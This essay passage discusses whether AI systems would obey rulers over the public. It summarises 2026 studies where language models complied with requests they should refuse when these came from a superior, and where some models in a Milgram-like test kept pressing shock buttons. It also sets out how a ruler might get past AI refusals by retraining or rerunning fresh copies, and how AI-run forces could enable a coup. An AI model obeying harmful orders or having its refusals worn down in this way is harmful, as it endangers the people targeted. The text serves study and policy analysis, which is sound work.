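*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether language models defer to rank. Six models played superiors and subordinates in 14 pairs, such as a principal and a teacher, or a police captain and a lieutenant. One character made a request that a model ought to refuse, and another model judged whether the other character complied.

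The subordinate complied with 7.4% to 11.5% of the superior's requests, depending on the model, while the superior complied with 5.2% to 8.1% of the subordinate's. Rank had some effect, since each model's compliance was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher when the request came from a superior, but the models still refused about nine in ten of those requests.

Some of the requests risked only slight harm, such as one to tell a dirty joke. Human checkers agreed with the judging model only about four times in five, which matters when the gaps are this small. Vijjini and colleagues also give two different gaps for one of the larger models, 2.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another. Within the model families they compared, larger models generally deferred less.

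When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no deference of this kind, its compliance with a superior's requests fell from 7.4% to 0.3%. Telling it to show a high degree of deference changed little. The instruction not to defer therefore mattered much more than the difference in rank, but in a real government, a ruler who controlled the AI's instructions could leave it out.

In Science News's *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini said the models were simply copying the dynamics of human conversation. If so, they might also copy the human tendency to respect expertise more than rank. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports that in 12-turn discussions between AI agents, characters presented as experts influenced the others more than those with formal authority did. This resembles Barnard's distinction between authority of leadership and authority of position.

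### A Milgram experiment for language models

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, put 11 models in the position of Milgram's volunteers. Each model was told to press buttons numbered 1 to 12, which supposedly gave a man increasingly strong shocks. A simple program played both the man and the experimenter. If the model refused, the experimenter insisted up to five times, ending with Milgram's line that the model had no other choice.

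The model began each reply with one word indicating whether it had pressed the button, and could then add comments. In some runs, Pihlakas and Dagohoy deleted these comments from the record that the model saw on later turns, as companies sometimes do to save money. They ran each model 30 times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 2,640 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which each model pressed the last button in the two conditions without threats or faked replies.

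| Model | Comments kept (of 30 runs) | Comments deleted (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, GLM-4.5-Air, Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy conclude that most models reached or approached the final shock, which is true of each model's most obedient run. With comments kept, however, the models pressed the last button in only 65 of 330 runs (20%), compared with Milgram's standard figure of 65%. The models varied widely, with one nearly always obeying to the end and six never doing so.

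DeepSeek never pressed the last button when it could read its earlier comments, but it did so in 18 of 30 runs when it could not. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that a model tends to continue the patterns it sees, so a long list of button presses, without the doubts that accompanied them, makes another press more likely. They have not tested this directly. If they are right, some of this obedience had little to do with the experimenter's authority.

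Some refusals also got lost. The program discarded any reply that did not begin in the required format and asked again, and the model sometimes complied on a later attempt. A human clerk, unlike the model, would notice that her refusals were being discarded. In the condition where comments were kept, the two gpt-oss models gave more than a third of their replies in the wrong format. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, though they haven't checked.

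The experiments used only open models, with content filters off, and included no tests of statistical significance. The models may also have recognised a famous experiment and treated it as a story. We therefore cannot infer from the results how a robot soldier would respond to an order to fire on a crowd.

The results do suggest that a machine's refusal would be easier to get around than a person's. Gemma pressed the last button in half of its runs, so anyone who wanted it pressed could start again with a fresh copy. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. A soldier given the same order again would remember refusing it, and might have told his friends.

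A general also cannot find out whether his soldiers would fire on a crowd until he orders them to. A ruler who controls a model can give it that order a thousand times in simulation, retrain it whenever it refuses, and put it in charge of weapons once it stops refusing. The model might behave differently when it recognised a test, but the ruler would still know far more about his army than the communist governments of 1989 knew about theirs.

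Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI model could also work against a ruler. Human soldiers wait to see what the others will do, whereas the copies would not need one of them to refuse first. If the model's makers had trained it to refuse illegal orders reliably, and the ruler could not retrain it, his whole army might refuse at once. Whether machines will be more obedient than soldiers depends mostly on who can change them. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup.

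### Fewer people, but more important ones

Sharp's defenders can reply that automation moves a government's dependence from one group of people to another. Suppose a government replaces 5,000 riot police with machines that need 200 operators and mechanics. If 100 of those workers stay at home, the government may lose half of its machines, whereas it would hardly have noticed the absence of 100 police officers.

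But a small group is easier to keep loyal. The government could pay each of the 200 people £400,000 a year for less than half of the old wage bill, and it could watch them closely. They would also have fewer relatives in the crowd. A ruler who depends on 200 well-paid specialists is still dependent, as Hume's emperor was on his guards, but this does little for anyone else, because Galtung's chain would have to reach one of those specialists.

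A second reply is that automation is slow and people can see it happening. Armies test weapons for years, and dockworkers notice a crane without a driver. Kulveit and colleagues answer that seeing the trend may not be enough to stop it, because each step looks sensible to the firm or ministry that takes it, and companies that profit can spend money to influence politicians and the public. Forethought adds that a war or an emergency could lead a government to deploy systems quickly. The reply is stronger against the gradual version of the argument than against the coup version, since the gradual version needs many institutions to make the same mistake for years.

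The best reply is that people can still refuse as long as somebody needs them. Their leverage may also shrink more slowly than the number of jobs. If a port automates 950 of its 1,000 jobs but its cranes still break down every day, the 50 mechanics who remain can stop the whole port. The workers would lose very little of their collective power to close it until a machine could repair the cranes.

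That final step could suddenly remove the remaining power. By then, the 950 people who had lost their jobs could no longer strike, and the 50 mechanics might prefer a large pay rise to a fight for everyone else. People who want to use their leverage therefore have to act early, when the danger still looks theoretical and their neighbours may think they are overreacting. The American dockworkers did act early, but they were protecting their own jobs, which is an easier cause to organise around than the future of democracy.

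### Holding a country with robots

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, suggests that mass protest may lose its force once robot soldiers will follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. One reader doubted that robots could hold a country. He replied that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. Without some acceptance, he argued, a ruler can get little wealth from a modern economy, because insurgents can deny him most of it.

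Another reader answered that a ruler might not want a modern economy. If robots could guard the mines and build more robots, he would need neither the population's work nor its approval. The first reader thought that no number of robots could protect the mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel it.

Their disagreement therefore comes down to how much violence a ruler would use and what he wants from the territory. A president who wants to govern a rich country needs teachers, engineers and shopkeepers to keep working, so Sharp's theory still applies to him. It applies much less to a ruler who only wants minerals and electricity, the case Galtung worried about. Privately owned weapons may not help much either. Von Knebel finds little correlation between an armed citizenry and democracy, and notes that Libyans had about 15 guns per 100 people and still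 needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

The most informative evidence would come from strikes and other absences in heavily automated places. A researcher could choose a port, a benefits office and a drone unit, and predict how long each would keep working if a particular group stayed home. The prediction has to come before the walkout, to rule out hindsight. If operators and mechanics walked out and the service stopped within a day, dependence would have shifted to them from the workers whom automation replaced, as Sharp's defenders expect. If the service ran for three months without them, very little dependence on people would remain.

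The argument about coups makes it important to watch for armed units that can operate for weeks with only a few people, and to track the rules about whose orders those units follow. Outside testers could give the AI systems controlling the units illegal orders that appear to come from a real superior, in conditions the systems could not easily distinguish from real operations. The testers should also try to retrain the systems to obey, since a ruler would do the same. A system that refused at first but complied after an afternoon of retraining would offer hardly any protection.

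Under the gradual argument, Kulveit and colleagues would expect governments to slowly become less responsive to ordinary people if labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30%, especially where governments taxed AI companies instead of wages. Researchers could test this by comparing schools, courts and the right to protest in countries where that share fell quickly and in similar countries where it did not. If these survived equally well in both groups, governments would seem to have had other reasons for treating people decently. But if the prediction is right, people might have too little power left to do much about it by the time it is confirmed.
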